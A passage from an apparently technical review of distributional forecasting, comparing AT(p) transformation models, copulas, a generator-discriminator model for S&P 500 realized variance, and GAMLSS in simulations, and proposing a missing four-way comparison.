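| Estimated distribution, Gumbel and t copulas | −1.028 | 0.392 |

Estimating the distribution improved the log score by about 0.02 and the CRPS by 0.5%. Pappert and Joe give no standard errors. If the daily differences in log score were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error over 365 days would be 0.01, so even the improvement in the log score would be only marginally significant.

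In the validation year, adding lags improved the log score more than estimating the distribution did. A normal distribution without lags scored −1.341. Adding ARMA terms raised the score by 0.27 to −1.072, and estimating the distribution raised it by another 0.02 to −1.054. The initial logarithm had probably already removed much of the skewness, leaving less for the estimated distribution to correct.

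The t copula lets extreme values cluster even in the limit, which an AT(p) model cannot do. Here it improved the log score by only 0.001 over Gaussian copulas. The data showed signs of dependence between high extremes, but a single year contains few such extremes, so average scores are a weak test of this feature. Pappert and Joe did not include a GARCH model, so their study does not test whether a changing variance would have helped more than a different shape.

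### Realized variance: the right scale can replace a flexible model

Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz's study of stock-market volatility shows how much the choice of scale matters. They forecast the realized variance of the S&P 500, a daily measure of volatility computed from five-minute returns. Their own model is a neural network G, called the generator, which turns normal noise Z and past values X into a simulated outcome G(Z, X). Repeated draws of Z give the predictive distribution.

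An AT(p) model with a normal base has the same form, with G(Z, X) = h⁻¹(m + Z). However, the generator's output need not increase with Z, and the past can change the distribution in any way the network can represent. The generator provides no density, so it cannot be fitted by maximum likelihood.

Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz therefore train the generator against a second network, the discriminator D, which assigns a number to each pair of outcome and past values. The criterion is

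E[ log s( D(Y, X) − D(G(Z, X), X) ) ] + log 2, with s(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the criterion, by giving real outcomes higher numbers than simulated ones, and adjusting the generator to make its outcomes harder to distinguish from real ones. With the best possible discriminator, the criterion is zero only if the simulated and true conditional distributions are the same. Estimation takes about a minute on a laptop.

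The data cover 4,096 trading days from April 1997 to August 2013, with the first 2,000 for estimation and the rest for testing. Realized variance has a skewness of 10.0 and a kurtosis of 167. Its logarithm has a skewness of 0.5 and a kurtosis of 3.6, close to the values of 0 and 3 for a normal distribution.

The main loss is QLIKE, which in its usual form equals the ratio of the outcome to the forecast, minus the logarithm of that ratio, minus 1. An outcome twice the forecast gives a loss of 0.31 and an outcome half the forecast gives 0.19, so QLIKE penalizes underestimating volatility more than overestimating it by the same factor. The table also gives the mean absolute error. All the losses are for forecasts of realized variance itself, whichever scale the model used, and lower is better. HAR is a standard volatility model that regresses realized variance on its recent daily, weekly and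 monthly averages.

| Model | QLIKE, fitted to levels | QLIKE, fitted to logs | Absolute error, levels | Absolute error, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR with five lags | 0.211 | 0.142 | 0.564 | 0.493 |
| HAR | 0.181 | 0.144 | 0.534 | 0.489 |
| Markov-switching AR | 0.204 | 0.140 | 0.571 | 0.497 |
| Generator | 0.147 | 0.143 | 0.521 | 0.501 |

On untransformed data, the generator's QLIKE is 19% lower than that of HAR, the best of the classical models. After a log transformation, the four models are almost equal, because the transformation reduces the AR model's QLIKE by a third and the generator's by only 3%. The AR model on log data scores 0.142, slightly better than the generator's 0.147 on untransformed data.

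Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz computed a 90% model confidence set, a group of models that are not statistically distinguishable from the best one. Under QLIKE, the set contains only one model fitted to levels, the generator, and every model fitted to logs except the constant forecast. Under mean squared error, it contains every model, including the constant forecast. The generator fitted to logs has the lowest mean squared error, at 3.20 compared with 3.46 for the log AR model, but the difference is not statistically clear.

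Much of the apparent need for a flexible model thus came from working on the wrong scale. This supports AT(p)'s approach of estimating the scale and keeping the dynamics simple. But what AT(p) could add here was limited, because analysts already know that volatility is easier to model in logs. An estimated h would be more useful for a series without an established transformation.

AT(p) was not among the models compared, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. QLIKE, squared error and absolute error evaluate point forecasts, so the study also does not show which model has the best predictive distribution. The log of realized variance still has some skewness, so an estimated transformation might improve the tails of the predictive distribution even if the point forecasts stay the same.

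### The cost of flexibility when the location-scale model is correct

Real data can't show how far each forecast is from the true distribution, but a simulation can. In their paper on conditional transformation models, Hothorn and colleagues simulated outcomes from

Y = (x_2 + Z)/(x_1 + 0.5),

where Z is standard normal, x_1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and x_2 is uniform between −2 and 2. Given the covariates, Y is normal with mean x_2/(x_1 + 0.5) and a variance between 0.44 and 4. The true model is therefore a Gaussian location-scale model. It is also a conditional transformation model with

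h(y | x) = (x_1 + 0.5) y − x_2.

They drew 100 samples of 200 observations and compared three methods: a conditional transformation model, a GAMLSS with the correct normal family, and a kernel estimator that assumes no parametric form. At each point on a grid of covariate values, they measured the average absolute difference between the true and estimated probabilities. They then recorded the smallest, median and largest difference over the grid.

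| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Median error | Transformation model and GAMLSS about equal, just under 0.02; kernel estimator worst |
| Largest error | Transformation model best; GAMLSS sometimes very inaccurate |
| Smallest error | GAMLSS better at some covariate values |

The GAMLSS results varied more from sample to sample, even though the model assumed the correct distribution. Hothorn and colleagues suggest this is because GAMLSS estimates the mean and variance separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same function of x_1. In the transformation model, the effects of the two covariates are additive on the transformed scale. The simulation therefore suited the transformation model, and a process with unrelated mean and variance functions might have favoured GAMLSS. Adding up to five irrelevant covariates increased the errors but did not change the ranking.

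So a transformation model need not lose accuracy when a location-scale model is correct, even with 200 observations. Brachem and Kneib found the same for normal errors with their penalised model. But the slope of the transformation in this simulation could change with x_1, whereas the slope of h in the AT(p) model cannot change with past values. The observations were also independent, so the simulation did not test forecasting from lags.

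### The comparison that is still missing

A direct test would fit four kinds of model to the same series, with the same lags and covariates. The models would differ in whether the past affects the forecast distribution through one number or two, and in whether the distribution's shape is estimated from the data or fixed in advance.

| | Shape fixed in advance | Shape estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Past acts through a location only | AR(p) | AT(p) |
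| Past acts through a location and a scale | AR with GARCH errors | AT(p) with a scale term, or GARCH with an estimated error distribution |

The AT(p) benchmark covers only the top row, and its ARIMA models differ from AT(p) in pooling and lag selection as well as shape. The household study compares a normal model from the bottom row with a transformation that can change in every respect. None of the studies described here covers all four cells, so they cannot separate the improvement due to shape from the improvement due to scale.

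Financial returns would be a demanding test for AT(p) models because the spread of returns changes more than their centre. *Forecasting dynamic return distributions based on ordered binary choice* (2017) compares a form of distribution regression for 29 stocks with two strong benchmarks that would suit such a test. One is an asymmetric GARCH model with skewed t errors. The other is filtered historical simulation, which fits a GARCH model and then draws future errors from its standardised residuals. Filtered historical simulation is particularly relevant because its variance depends on past returns and its error distribution is estimated from the data. If an AT(p) model beat only a GARCH model with normal errors, the normal assumption might explain the difference.

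The test should update every model with each new observation and report the log score and the CRPS, both for each series and on average. It should also measure interval coverage separately after calm and turbulent periods, and include forecasts several steps ahead.
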